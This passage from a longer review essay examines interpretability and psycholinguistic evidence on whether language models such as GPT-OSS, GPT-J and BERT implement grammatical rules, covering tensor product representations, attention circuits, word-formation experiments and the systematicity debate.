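The two products measure how far each vector extends along $a$. The swap replaces the base's value along $a$ with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to $a$ unchanged.

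The strongest test trained the direction on six of the constructions and applied it to the seventh. In three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, the direction still had a substantial effect. It had much less effect in two control tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "Last night some man ran". This second control called for the same choice between a full stop and "him", so the weaker effect there shows that the direction did not simply force a full stop.

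Because the test constructions played no part in choosing the direction, this is better evidence than a high score on new sentences of the same type. It is hard to explain if the model learned each construction separately. (The controls were different sentences in the same trained models, so a comparison with untrained copies would strengthen the case.)

The transfer was uneven, however. It was weaker when one sentence had "who" and the other had "what", even within the same construction. A rule for fillers and gaps should ignore this difference, since it applies to people and things alike. Transfer also tended to run from frequent constructions to rarer ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model learns separate mechanisms for the constructions it encounters often and reuses them for rare constructions that resemble them. There were exceptions, and seven constructions are too few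 to establish the trend, but if this explanation is right, the model would have a family of related mechanisms instead of one general rule.

Transfer from short sentences to longer ones was weaker still. A direction trained on one-clause sentences worked at the start of two-clause sentences, where nothing yet indicated that a second clause was coming. Its effect dropped at the first verb and recovered by the last one. If the model applied the same operation in every clause, the effect should have been more stable. The researchers also point out that human grammar may be less uniform than textbook rules, so uneven transfer alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

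### Binding words to positions

A direction for "filler waiting" is a single feature, while most linguistic rules need a structure with several parts. To turn "cats chase dogs" into a passive sentence, for example, a system must represent which noun is the subject and which is the object. Adding up the vectors for the three words would not be enough, because "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

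McCoy and colleagues examined whether trained networks solve this problem with tensor product representations, the method that Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each item in a structure, called a *filler*, has a vector, and so does each position, called a *role*. (These fillers have nothing to do with gaps.) Pairing the two is called role-filler binding. For fillers $f_i$ in roles $r_i$, the vector for the whole structure is

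$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. Consider "house boat", which is a kind of boat, and "boat house", which is a kind of house. Let the fillers be house = (1, 2) and boat = (3, 0), and let the roles be first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1). For "house boat", we get

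$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

For "boat house", the same calculation gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

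The grids differ, although both phrases contain the same two words. We can also recover the words by multiplying the grid by the vector for each position. For "house boat", multiplying by the vector for "first" gives (2, 4), which is twice the vector for "house", and multiplying by the vector for "second" gives (6, 0), which is twice the vector for "boat".

$W$ and $b$ turn the grid into a vector of the size the network uses. In the simplest case, $W$ places the rows end to end and $b$ is zero, so "house boat" becomes (4, −2, 2, 2). In general, $W$ can stretch and rotate the space and $b$ can shift it, so the pattern is no longer visible in the numbers. The same $W$ and $b$ have to work for every input.

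The equation therefore requires that replacing "house" with "tree" in the first position change the final vector by the same amount, whatever the second word is. A network that stored each phrase as an unrelated vector would not fit the equation, so the method can fail. Unrestricted alignment maps, by contrast, can find any algorithm in a network that gets the answers right.

### Replacing the vectors with an equation

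For the test, McCoy and colleagues collected the vectors that a network produced for many inputs and stated in advance which fillers and roles each input contained. They trained the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to fit the equation to the network's vectors as closely as possible. For new inputs, they replaced the network's vectors with the equation's and ran the rest of the network. If the output was still correct, the equation had captured the information that the rest of the network needed to produce it.

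The first tests used small networks that reversed lists of up to six letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, replacement preserved at least 99.98 percent of the correct answers in all ten copies of the network. Positions from the right alone worked nearly as well, but positions from the left alone worked badly. When every letter had the same role, so that the equation ignored order, the network mostly failed. Across four types of network and three tasks that depended on order, roles that gave positions from both ends preserved at least 97 percent of the correct answers on average.

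Another set of roles identified each letter by its neighbours, much like the triples in Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network. It always did worse than the roles based on position from both ends, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21. So the equation doesn't succeed merely because it has many adjustable numbers. The method also doesn't find ordered structure everywhere, since the version of the equation that ignores order worked fairly well when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant.

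The researchers then studied seven large language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. These models produce a vector for every token in every layer, so the researchers chose the vector for the full stop, where information about the whole sentence might collect. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. The network reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, even when they replaced the vector with the equation's version, which used only the roles "subject", "verb" and "object".

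Simple sentences can't show whether these roles are grammatical, because the subject is always the second word. With more varied sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", roles based on word position worked much better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained the reconstructing network to write out a parse tree. The vector at the full stop seems to store mainly a sequence of words. That sequence is a symbolic structure, but it isn't the one a grammar assigns, so it shouldn't count as a grammatical rule.

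The equation's vectors often worked better than the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reconstructing network reproduced 71 percent of the varied sentences exactly from the model's vectors and 96 percent from the equation's. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model realises the structure only approximately, which is part of their case for limitivism.

### Editing a sentence inside GPT-OSS

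The experiments with full stops do not show that the language models use this structure, because a new network did the reading. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, using arithmetic problems, syllogisms, short computer programs and three grammatical tasks: making a sentence passive, changing its verbs to the present tense, and turning it into a question. They replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the prompt in all 25 layers, then let GPT-OSS itself produce the answer.

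The best roles differed from task to task. For the grammatical tasks, they were positions such as "subject noun" or "adjective of the object". In the equation, the vector for each word also contained all the earlier words, with a role for each combination of positions. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would contain "spy" in a role meaning "the subject noun, as it affects the object noun". With these roles, average accuracy was at most about 2.4 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own.

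A good imitation of the whole vector might still work for reasons unrelated to its parts, so they also edited the parts. Because the equation is a sum, they could subtract the vector for one filler in one role and add the vector for another. They made these edits to GPT-OSS's real vectors and checked whether its answer changed as it should. Some of the results were:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
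| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Average over all 31 types of edit | 90.3% |

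For example, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

The equation was trained only to reproduce vectors, not on the effects of edits as an alignment map is. Its score of 90.3 percent is therefore much more persuasive than a similar score from an alignment map.

Moving a relative clause can also test agreement. Suppose the task is to put "The tutors helped the doctor who praised the clown" into the present tense. The correct answer contains "the doctor who praises the clown". If the edit attaches the clause to "the tutors", the answer should contain "the tutors who praise the clown". "Praised" is the same for singular and plural, so GPT-OSS has to get the number from the noun that the clause now belongs to. At least some of the successful edits required this change in agreement, which a grammar predicts and which nobody trained the equation to produce.

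Perhaps the edits only changed the order of the words. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, an edit that moves "popular" to "librarian" takes the adjective from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence the adjective moves to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to the phrase that modifies the object. If only order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work for the other. GPT-OSS answered as predicted every time with the correct edit and never with the other sentence's edit. The difference was smaller for some sentences with relative clauses, where the wrong edit still worked 39 percent of the time in one direction and 61 percent in the other. So GPT-OSS uses grammatical positions in these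 tasks, although order probably plays some part.

When the researchers edited only the vectors of the word they were changing, replacing its filler still worked nearly as well as before, but changing its role often failed. Information about a word's identity seems to be stored mostly in that word's vectors, while information about its position in the structure is spread across the vectors of the words that follow.

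### Words in positions the equation has not seen

A structured code and a long list can produce the same vectors. Like Evans's speaker with the list, GPT-OSS might have one entry for "doctor as subject" and an unrelated entry for "doctor as object". The equation can fit such a list if its filler and role vectors are large enough, because each pair can then have its own vector.

McCoy and colleagues distinguished the two possibilities by leaving some pairs out of the equation's training data. In the experiments with letters, for instance, the data included C in other positions and other letters in third place, but not C in third place. The equation can predict the missing vector from these other cases if the network combines letters and positions systematically, but not if each pair has an unrelated vector.

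Even without a systematic code, the equation might guess. When $n$ pairs in an input are new, it can place the familiar items correctly and put the remaining $n$ items into the remaining $n$ places at random, which succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

For three new pairs, this is one in six. The researchers checked the method on two networks whose codes they had designed. The equation handled new pairs well for the network with a systematic code and failed completely for the one whose code was a list.

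On GPT-OSS, the equation did much better than this baseline in all six tasks except arithmetic. The researchers measured accuracy on the examples they had used to tune the method, with two new pairs in each. It was 100 percent for programs and the three grammatical tasks, 94 percent for syllogisms, and 43 percent for arithmetic, where guessing would give 50 percent. The equation also generalised well for the full stops in all seven models, except in some of their first layers.

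Success sometimes depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the equation needed. For full stops in three of the models, accuracy on new pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 percent with it. The result still holds, because no penalty could help the equation predict a vector unrelated to the others. But success on familiar pairs proves little, because the equation could reproduce those pairs even without the penalty.

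I think this is the best evidence so far that language models have structured representations rather than lists. However, it only concerns how the models encode combinations. The researchers withheld the pairs from the equation, but the networks had seen them, or could have, in training. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a network can handle combinations that are new to it, and networks often do badly on those.

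The researchers also chose the fillers and roles. That is reasonable for arithmetic or simple English sentences, where the relevant positions are known, but the method can only test structures that someone has thought of. It also doesn't identify the exact structure. If a network recorded only positions from the left, an equation with positions from both ends would still fit, because the extra information need not affect its output. A simple program could also solve all the tasks perfectly, so the results may not extend to the large part of ordinary language that no simple program can handle.

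### Rules that operate on the structure

Suppose GPT-OSS represents "swimmer" as the subject and "accountant" as the object of "The swimmer avoided the accountant". To make the sentence passive, it still has to put "accountant" first, add "was" and "by", and put "swimmer" last. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the input, let it produce the output as usual, and did not analyse how it made these changes. They say they have not explained how networks build these representations or what later processing does with them.

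That later processing could follow a rule that treats whatever noun is the object in the same way. It could also consist of a large collection of overlapping tendencies that takes a structured representation as input, with different weights having the most influence for different verbs or types of noun. The successful edits are evidence against the model relying only on a stored list of sentences, because they create new arrangements that GPT-OSS handles correctly. But they don't show whether one operation or many produced the answers.

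*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines the operations that Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, uses to work out an abstract rule from examples in its prompt. For example, if the prompt contains "lamp river lamp" and "stone apple stone", followed by "cloud table", the next word should be "cloud", because the rule is that the third word repeats the first.

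They describe a mechanism with three stages. Each stage consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry out attention:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* replace the words with variables, according to how the words are related. "Lamp river lamp" becomes A B A, and so does "stone apple stone".
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern of variables. After A B, they predict A.
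3. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that A stands for in the current case, which is "cloud".

Pinker and Prince objected that the 1986 network had no variable and so could never learn "copy the stem". A mechanism that converts any word into A, predicts A and then retrieves the word does have a variable, and it can copy words without a separate link for each one. It also provides a closer step-by-step match to a symbolic procedure than a result about representations can, because each stage corresponds to a step of the procedure.

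But the rule in this case comes from the prompt. A model has to learn English agreement in training and apply it without examples in the prompt, and the same heads may have no role in that. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms of this kind. That claim goes further than finding such a mechanism in one type of task, especially where grammar is concerned.

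A follow-up study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), trained new transformers on a task of this type. They also developed symbol abstraction heads, so these heads do not require training on vast amounts of text. The heads inferred the rule from the example, and a separate mechanism, which the study describes as a rotation, applied it to the new case. The new networks reproduced only some of the features found in pretrained models, so transformers may not all follow the same steps.

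For tasks closer to grammar, researchers have traced *circuits*, groups of connected components that carry out a computation. Boleda describes one that Kevin Wang and others found in 2023 in a small version of GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others prevent the model from attending to the repeated name, and a third group copies the other name.

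The paper describes the circuit's task as identifying the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. But no part of the circuit, as described, represents giving or receiving. The circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. For sentences of this form, this procedure gives the same answer as the grammatical rule, but it is a different rule. Later work by Merullo and others supports this reading. They found that the model uses some of the same components in a task about the colours of objects, which has a different syntax. The circuit has meaningful parts that interact in an orderly way, but it doesn't follow a rule that a linguist would have written down. Pinker and Prince's revisionist category fits it better than elimination or the implementation of a familiar grammar.

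Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024) report a better candidate for a familiar rule, a single circuit in the multilingual model Gemma 2B that handles subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish. The two languages have different nouns and verb endings, so links between particular English words could not explain a circuit that works in both. The circuit must respond to something more general, and grammatical number is the obvious possibility. To establish that it implements the rule, researchers would also have to check that the same components still take the number from the subject when the construction changes, for example when the subject follows the verb, as in "On the table are the keys".

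## Evidence that language models generalise without rules

A language model that handles an invented word correctly must have generalised, because it cannot have memorised the word. It may have applied a rule, or it may have treated the new word like the most similar words in its training data. For subject-verb agreement, both methods nearly always give the same answer, so researchers have looked for parts of language where the answers differ.

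### What each method predicts

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule as a pattern whose output depends only on a symbolic description of the input, so how often people use a word should not affect the output.

Generalisation by similarity, or analogy, depends on stored examples. English speakers often judge that the past tense of the invented verb *spling* should be *splang*, because *spling* resembles *sing*, *ring* and *sink*. They do so even though adding *-ed* is much more common than changing the vowel.

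The two accounts also differ over what speakers store in memory. In traditional rule theories, speakers have to store *rotate*, because nothing predicts that this sound has this meaning, but they need not store *rotated*, because the rule supplies it. How often they have heard *rotated* should therefore make no difference. In analogy theories, speakers store *rotated* too, and it can influence how they treat other verbs.

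| Word | Applying a rule | Comparing with stored examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent regular word | Same treatment as any word that fits the rule | Very reliable, because the memory of the word itself is strong |
| Rare regular word | Same treatment | Less reliable if similar words take different endings |
| Invented word | Same treatment | Follows the most similar stored words |

A system could also use rules for regular forms and analogy for irregular ones, or store many regular forms and apply a rule only to words it has never encountered.

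### *Cormasivity* or *cormasiveness*?

Hofmann and colleagues studied how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. They chose GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could check which words it contained and how often. In the Pile, adjectives in *-ish* form nouns only with *-ness*, as in *selfishness*, and adjectives in *-able* mostly take *-ity*, as in *availability*. The other two endings in the main test are less regular. Adjectives in *-ive* have 4,508 nouns with *-ity* and 2,438 with *-ness*, while those in *-ous* have 1,372 with *-ity* and 2,450 with *-ness*.

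The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each ending, such as *friquish*, *tegornable*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*. They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile. They then used 12 prompts to compare the probabilities that GPT-J gave to each adjective's two possible nouns.

To interpret GPT-J's choices, they trained two psychological models on pairs of adjectives and nouns from the Pile. The rule model, the Minimal Generalization Learner, builds rules much like the learner that Pinker and Prince sketched in 1988, and scores each rule by its reliability. It gives an invented adjective the ending that the best matching rule prescribes.

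The analogy model, called the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It compares a new adjective $x$ with every stored adjective $w$ that has a noun in *-ity* and adds up the similarities:

$$S_{\text{-ity}}(x)=\sum_{w}n_w\,\mathrm{sim}(x,w)$$

It does the same for *-ness* and chooses the ending with the larger total. The weight $n_w$ can be 1 for every word or the number of times the noun occurs in the Pile. The researchers tried both weightings in this model and in the rule model.

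The analogy model's prediction for the invented adjective *pepulative* depends on whether it counts each word once or counts every occurrence. Of the nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 end in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*, so counting each word once favours *pepulativity*. But *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times and *manipulativity* 26 times. If we count occurrences and *manipulative* has a similarity of 0.9 to *pepulative*, it adds about 1,390 to the total for *-ness* and 23 to the total for *-ity*. The model then predicts *pepulativeness*, as GPT-J did. The rule model predicts *pepulativity* with either way of counting, because its most reliable matching rule adds *-ity* after *-tive*.

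The table shows how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Ending | Rules, counting words | Rules, counting occurrences | Analogy, counting words | Analogy, counting occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The models made identical predictions for the two regular endings, so these cases cannot show which method GPT-J used. For the other two endings, the analogy model that counts occurrences matched GPT-J best.

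Its lead is small, however. With 50 adjectives per ending, its lead of 2.6 percentage points over the best rule model for *-ive* is little more than one adjective and was not statistically significant. The lead of 4.6 points for *-ous* was significant but is only two or three adjectives. The winning model still disagreed with GPT-J about three times in ten. When both models counted distinct words instead of occurrences, the analogy model did worse than the rule model on both endings, so analogy alone did not help.

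Hofmann and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules to form these nouns. The results with invented adjectives support the narrower conclusion that GPT-J does not follow the rules this particular learner found. A different set of rules might match its choices better. All of this evidence concerns outputs, so it can weaken the case for a rule but does not identify the mechanism that produced them. Even an analogy model uses discrete symbols, because it has to choose between two fixed endings.

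### Does frequency rule out a rule?

Hofmann and colleagues therefore ran a further test to see whether GPT-J might use rules at least for the regular endings. In the preprint of the study, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, list candidates that amount to this:

```
adjective in -ed, -ing, -ish or -less  →  add -ness
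adjective in -able, -al, -ar or -ic    →  add -ity
```

If GPT-J used the rule for *-ness*, its confidence in *selfishness* over *selfishity* should not depend on how often *selfishness* occurred in training. The researchers measured this confidence as the difference between the two nouns' log probabilities. They considered only adjectives for which the Pile contained just one of the two nouns, and compared nouns that occurred at most 10 times with those that occurred more than 100 times.

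GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns for all ten adjective endings and with every prompt. The effect was small for endings that nearly always form their nouns in the same way, and larger for endings such as *-ive*, whose adjectives are divided between different noun forms. How evenly they were divided accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the effect. An analogy model would predict this pattern, because a strong memory of the noun matters most when similar adjectives form their nouns in different ways. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the ten endings by rule.

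These words, however, were in GPT-J's training data. For 89.5 percent of 48,995 adjectives, the model preferred the noun that was more frequent in the Pile, so it clearly retained a lot of information about individual words. It could store *selfishness* and still use a rule for the invented adjective *friquish*. Hofmann and colleagues mention that models may memorise examples but generalise only by rules, and a frequency effect on memorised words does not exclude this. The effect does count against the traditional assumption that a rule makes storage unnecessary. Only invented words test generalisation directly, and the results for invented words with regular endings fit rules and analogy equally well.

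Requiring no frequency effect at all is also a strict standard for a transformer. According to the preprint, transformers like GPT-J always give some attention to every part of their input, so even irrelevant parts of a word may have some influence. With one of the 12 prompts, GPT-J preferred *turgeishity* and *prienishity* to the regular forms in *-ness*. Errors like these are evidence against an exact rule, but a few would be expected if networks only approximate rules.

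An earlier study of agreement shows that frequency can matter even where something like a rule is at work. In 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues trained copies of BERT from scratch to control how often particular verb forms appeared. BERT often chose the right form for subject-verb pairs that never occurred together in its training data. However, its accuracy depended heavily on how frequent the verb form was, both in absolute terms and compared with the verb's other form. Wei and colleagues thought this was consistent with a system that generally applies the agreement rule but is less accurate when one verb form is much more common than the other, or when a word is too rare for the system to have learned whether it is singular or plural.

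Suppose a network correctly identifies the grammatical number of 99 percent of common nouns and 80 percent of rare ones, and then always applies the agreement rule. It will choose the right verb at the same rates. The rule treats common and rare plurals alike, so the frequency effect comes entirely from recognising the noun's number. To test this explanation, researchers could check whether the errors are consistent. If a network has misclassified a rare plural as singular, it should use singular verbs and "itself" rather than "themselves" with that noun in every construction. If it relies on similar phrases instead, its errors should vary with the surrounding words.

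### Comparisons with people

The history of English suggests that people, like neural networks, are sensitive to frequency. Common verbs have kept irregular past forms such as *said*, *took* and *came*, while rarer verbs that were once irregular, such as *writhe*, *flay* and *spew*, have become regular. The preprint attributes this change to analogy overriding weak memories of the irregular forms. If people are sensitive to frequency, a network's sensitivity to it does not make the network unlike them, although frequency can affect people and networks in different ways.

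Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose a noun for each of the same invented adjectives, and took the majority choice as the human answer. For the regular endings, the psychological models agreed with people every time. The results for the less regular endings were:

| Compared with people's choices | *-ive* | *-ous* |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy, counting words | 76% | 64% |
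| Rules, counting words | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-J | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

People seem to count how many different words follow a pattern, so they treat *manipulativeness* as one example however often they have heard it. GPT-J gives more weight to words that occur often. GPT-4's answers matched people's even less often than GPT-J's did, and less often than random guesses would. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the larger model may rely even more on frequency, though comparing two models cannot establish a trend.

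The analogy model's lead over the rule model here is again only two adjectives out of 50 for *-ive* and four for *-ous*. So the study gives modest evidence that people form these nouns by analogy, and better evidence that GPT-J and GPT-4 form them differently from people.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-J benefits from familiar parts inside rare words. People find a word like *precancellation* familiar even if they have rarely seen it, because they know its parts. For 2,835 rare English words, people gave higher familiarity ratings to those with recognisable parts, but GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities than the others. Pierrehumbert, one of the researchers, concludes in Ravindran's *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert* that language models have no mental dictionary and cannot spot known words inside complex ones. That conclusion seems too strong, since a model could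 recognise every part of *precancellation* and still give it a low probability because the word is rare.

Similar comparisons had already revived the dispute over the English past tense. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a network that reads a verb as a sequence of sounds and produces its past form one sound at a time, so it does not need the sound triples that the 1986 network used. They found that it overcame most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms and reported that it treated invented verbs much as people do.

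A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same kind of network repeatedly and found that its fit to people's judgements varied from one copy to the next. Even combined, the copies fit those judgements less well than an older rule-based model, the Minimal Generalization Learner that Hofmann and colleagues later used. The network had learned to form past tenses, which answers the objection that such networks cannot, but explicit rules still better explained how people treat new verbs.

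### Known words in new positions

Invented words test whether a network can extend a pattern to a new word. A network should also be able to handle a familiar word in a new position. In a 2020 study that McCoy and colleagues describe, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. The word *hedgehog* appeared only as a subject during training, and the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object in the test.

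This is direct evidence against the claim that the networks had learned a linguistic rule. A rule that interprets objects should apply to any noun in that position. If a network correctly interprets every noun that appeared as an object in training but fails on *hedgehog*, it has learned something narrower than the rule.

Replacing words can also disturb the grammatical structure that probes find. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, replaced words in ordinary sentences with others of the same part of speech, for example *as* with *because*, to keep the grammar the same. They tested how well probes could still recover the sentence's tree, the tree's depth, the word at its root and each word's part of speech. For each set of sentences, they measured the largest drop in accuracy they could cause with a limited number of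 replacements.

The probes' accuracy was just as fragile for BERT as for Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give a word the same vector in every sentence. GloVe's accuracy was also sometimes competitive with BERT's. This suggests that much of the probes' success came from information about individual words. But the worst drop is weak evidence of how often ordinary replacements cause errors. The weakness could also be in the probes, since the researchers trained them on the original sentences, and BERT's later layers may extract the structure differently.

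In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) got a different result with a more specific test. They wanted to separate a noun's position from the role we would expect it to play. We can tell who did the chopping in "The chef chopped the onion" from the words alone, but in "The onion chopped the chef" we have to rely on their order.

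Researchers trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary sentences. They then tested the probes on sentences in which they had swapped the subject and object. In the early layers of BERT and GPT-2, the probes mostly classified a noun by the role it usually has. In the later layers, they usually classified the same noun correctly in both positions. A probe that had merely learned that a noun such as "onion" tends to be an object would have failed on the swapped sentence. A noun's rough position doesn't fully explain the result either, because accuracy on nouns in unusual roles fell to nearly chance when the researchers shuffled each sentence so that no word moved more than two places.

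So at least some of the information in these models is about grammatical role, not just familiar words. The experiment only read the models' vectors, so it does not show that a rule uses this information. The researchers also had not removed sentences about onions from the training data, which may have included some with onions as subjects, such as "The onion made the chef cry".

### Does the systematicity challenge still stand?

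*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* defends the part of the 1988 argument that its opponents took most seriously. We can set it out in five premises:

1. People's abilities come in linked sets. Whoever understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".
2. A theory of the mind has to explain this link, and merely reproducing the behaviour does not explain it.
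3. Symbolic systems explain it by default, because they represent a sentence by representing its parts and their arrangement.
4. Neural networks with a general-purpose design do not guarantee it by default.
5. Newer ways of training such networks have not changed this.

Therefore the challenge still stands.

Premise 1 is less certain than it seems. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues point out that people often use heuristics where a symbolic system would follow a rule and that, like language models, they let their knowledge of the world affect whether they accept an argument as logically valid. However, these are mostly errors in applying an ability. They do not produce speakers who understand "Ann introduced Bill" but not "Bill introduced Ann", so the absence of such speakers still needs explaining.

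The case for premise 2 is easiest to see in a language with only four sentences: "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". A system could store them as a list, which may be the most efficient way to implement such a small language. But a list could just as easily contain only three of them, so it would not explain why every speaker had all four. Even perfect performance by a network would therefore not satisfy premise 2.

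Premise 3 depends on the words "by default", because one can design a symbolic system in which only Ann may be a subject. The paper argues that such a system needs an extra restriction, which someone would have to justify, whereas the simplest system allows every arrangement. So a symbolic system does not guarantee systematicity either, but exceptions to it need extra justification.

A defender of networks could use a similar argument against premise 4. Griffiths and colleagues stress that networks learn from data that symbolic systems generated. Human language is full of rearrangements, so training might make it inefficient for a network to treat each one separately. The task and the training would then explain systematicity, rather than the network's design. This explanation works only if networks do become systematic when they learn from such data, and Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge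 that newer architectures alone have not achieved this, even with perfectly systematic training data.

### A test of training by meta-learning

Premise 5 is about Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's claim, published in *Nature* in 2023, that a standard transformer could be as systematic as people if it was trained by meta-learning. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. Each task here was a tiny artificial language in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on discs. If *fep* means a blue disc and *blicket* means "repeat three times", then *fep blicket* means three blue discs. The network received several examples and a new phrase in a single input, and had to produce the right discs.

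The 2026 paper re-examines the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. One of the test phrases has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", with invented words in place of the English ones. "Red surround blue" gives red, blue, red. "Blue thrice" gives three blues. "After" puts the second group before the first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The phrase differs only slightly from one they had tested successfully, which has "blue" in place of "red".

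Across 4,320 combinations of words and colours, the network gave the correct answer about 46 percent of the time. If we also accept an answer that groups the words differently, the figure is 70 percent. Presenting the examples in random order raised the two figures to 64 and 86 percent. Accuracy also varied with the colours, which should have made no difference. With the examples in fixed order, the network got 62 percent right when it had to use green in a new way, and 16 percent when it had to use yellow in a new way.

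The network failed on other phrases too. Of 100 randomly generated phrases, it got 51 right with every combination of words and colours, 24 with only some combinations, and 25 with none.

The network failed worst on operations slightly different from those in its training, which had produced results two to eight discs long. It could learn from examples to repeat a disc three times, but not nine times, or even once. It also failed to copy an answer already in its input if the operation fell outside this range. New networks trained without any operation of length four could not reliably handle that length, even though their training included lengths three and five.

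These results are strong evidence that this network had not learned a general rule for repetition. But the experiments covered only small networks trained on one kind of task, so they do not support the paper's much broader conclusion that current networks with general-purpose designs fail to behave systematically. Nobody tested people on the new phrases, although it would be surprising if people who had learned to repeat something three times and five times could not repeat it four times.

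### When an error does not show that a rule is missing

An error does not necessarily show that a rule is absent. People struggle with "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away", but linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than a missing rule for relative clauses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some of networks' failures on long inputs may have a similar explanation.

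This reply needs an independent reason to think that the network has the relevant limit. For long sentences, researchers could check whether errors increase with length in every task, whatever the rule. Limited memory cannot explain why a network that repeats a disc eight times fails to repeat it once. Between two and eight repetitions, the network was less accurate on longer results, but its training data also contained fewer of them. Changing how often each length occurred in training also changed the pattern of success. So the distribution of the training data explains the errors better than a shortage of memory does.

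The defence that people also make mistakes may show that a network is a good model of people, but not that the network implements rules. If people and networks both form words by analogy, their similarity is no evidence that either has a rule.

There is more support for the reply that better training helps. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, report that meta-learning has improved how networks infer and combine rules, learn categories, and use new words after a few examples. In their view, networks trained this way account for the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do. The failures with one and nine repetitions show a limit on this progress, since the networks became systematic mainly within the range of their training. Meta-learning still helped, because the network could handle many new phrases within that range.

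None of the failures described so far comes from a large language model newer than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, though some of the small networks are recent. GPT-4 scored 58 percent on Lake and Baroni's task, according to their supplementary material. The studies of BERT, GPT-J and small networks show that good performance on language does not require fully general rules, but they do not measure how often the best current models fail on new combinations.

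There are reasons to expect neural networks to get better at generalising. Griffiths and colleagues describe language models that can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in training. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67 percent of sentences had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence. But changes in capitalisation or spelling can still make language models respond unsafely to dangerous requests. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever but has not closed.

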